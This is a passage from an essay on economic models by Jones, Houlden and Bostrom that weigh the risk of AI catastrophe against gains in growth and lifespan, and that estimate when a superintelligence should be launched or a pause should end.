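| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With gamma at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives would justify a far larger risk because they don't lose value the way extra money does, and a person who avoids dying of cancer gains the same thing as one who avoids dying in an AI catastrophe. Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore rests on medical benefits.

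Jones has since become more cautious about growth. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti predicts that AI will raise output by only 4% after 20 years, because slow tasks hold back fast ones. This low estimate matters less than it seems, since growth alone never justified much risk unless gamma, the measure of risk aversion, was low.

Jones's model compares adopting the AI with never having it, so it exaggerates what is at stake in a temporary pause. It also leaves out safety research, which could reduce the risk during a pause. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is best in some cases.

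Neither version accounts for how much narrow systems could achieve by themselves, which can change the answer considerably. In a simple example from Jones, everyone lives for a fixed number of years and AI doubles that number from 100 to 200. Ignoring money, a risk of up to 50% is then worth taking. If narrow systems and existing models could raise lifespans to 150 years without the dangerous AI, the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 150/200, or 25%.

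In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, and it falls to 33% if people gain only 20 extra years. Bostrom doesn't present either figure as an acceptable level of risk, since the calculation leaves out a great deal, including the option of waiting.

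When he adds that option, the best date depends on how fast the risk falls. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the wait also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

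Bostrom's more detailed models mostly favour moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. On this view, a frontier pause today would come too early, because researchers learn most about safety from the system they intend to launch. Giving weight to future generations could justify much longer delays, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He also stresses that pauses may go wrong in practice, for instance by driving research into secret military programmes.

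In this model too, medical advances from narrow AI reduce the harm done by waiting. If advances that didn't require superintelligence halved the ordinary death rate now, the best wait in the 20% case would lengthen from eight months to 6.6 years under Bostrom's formula. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing therapy from specialised AI could make the best date considerably later, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a therapy is. No narrow system has yet reduced death rates by anywhere near that much.
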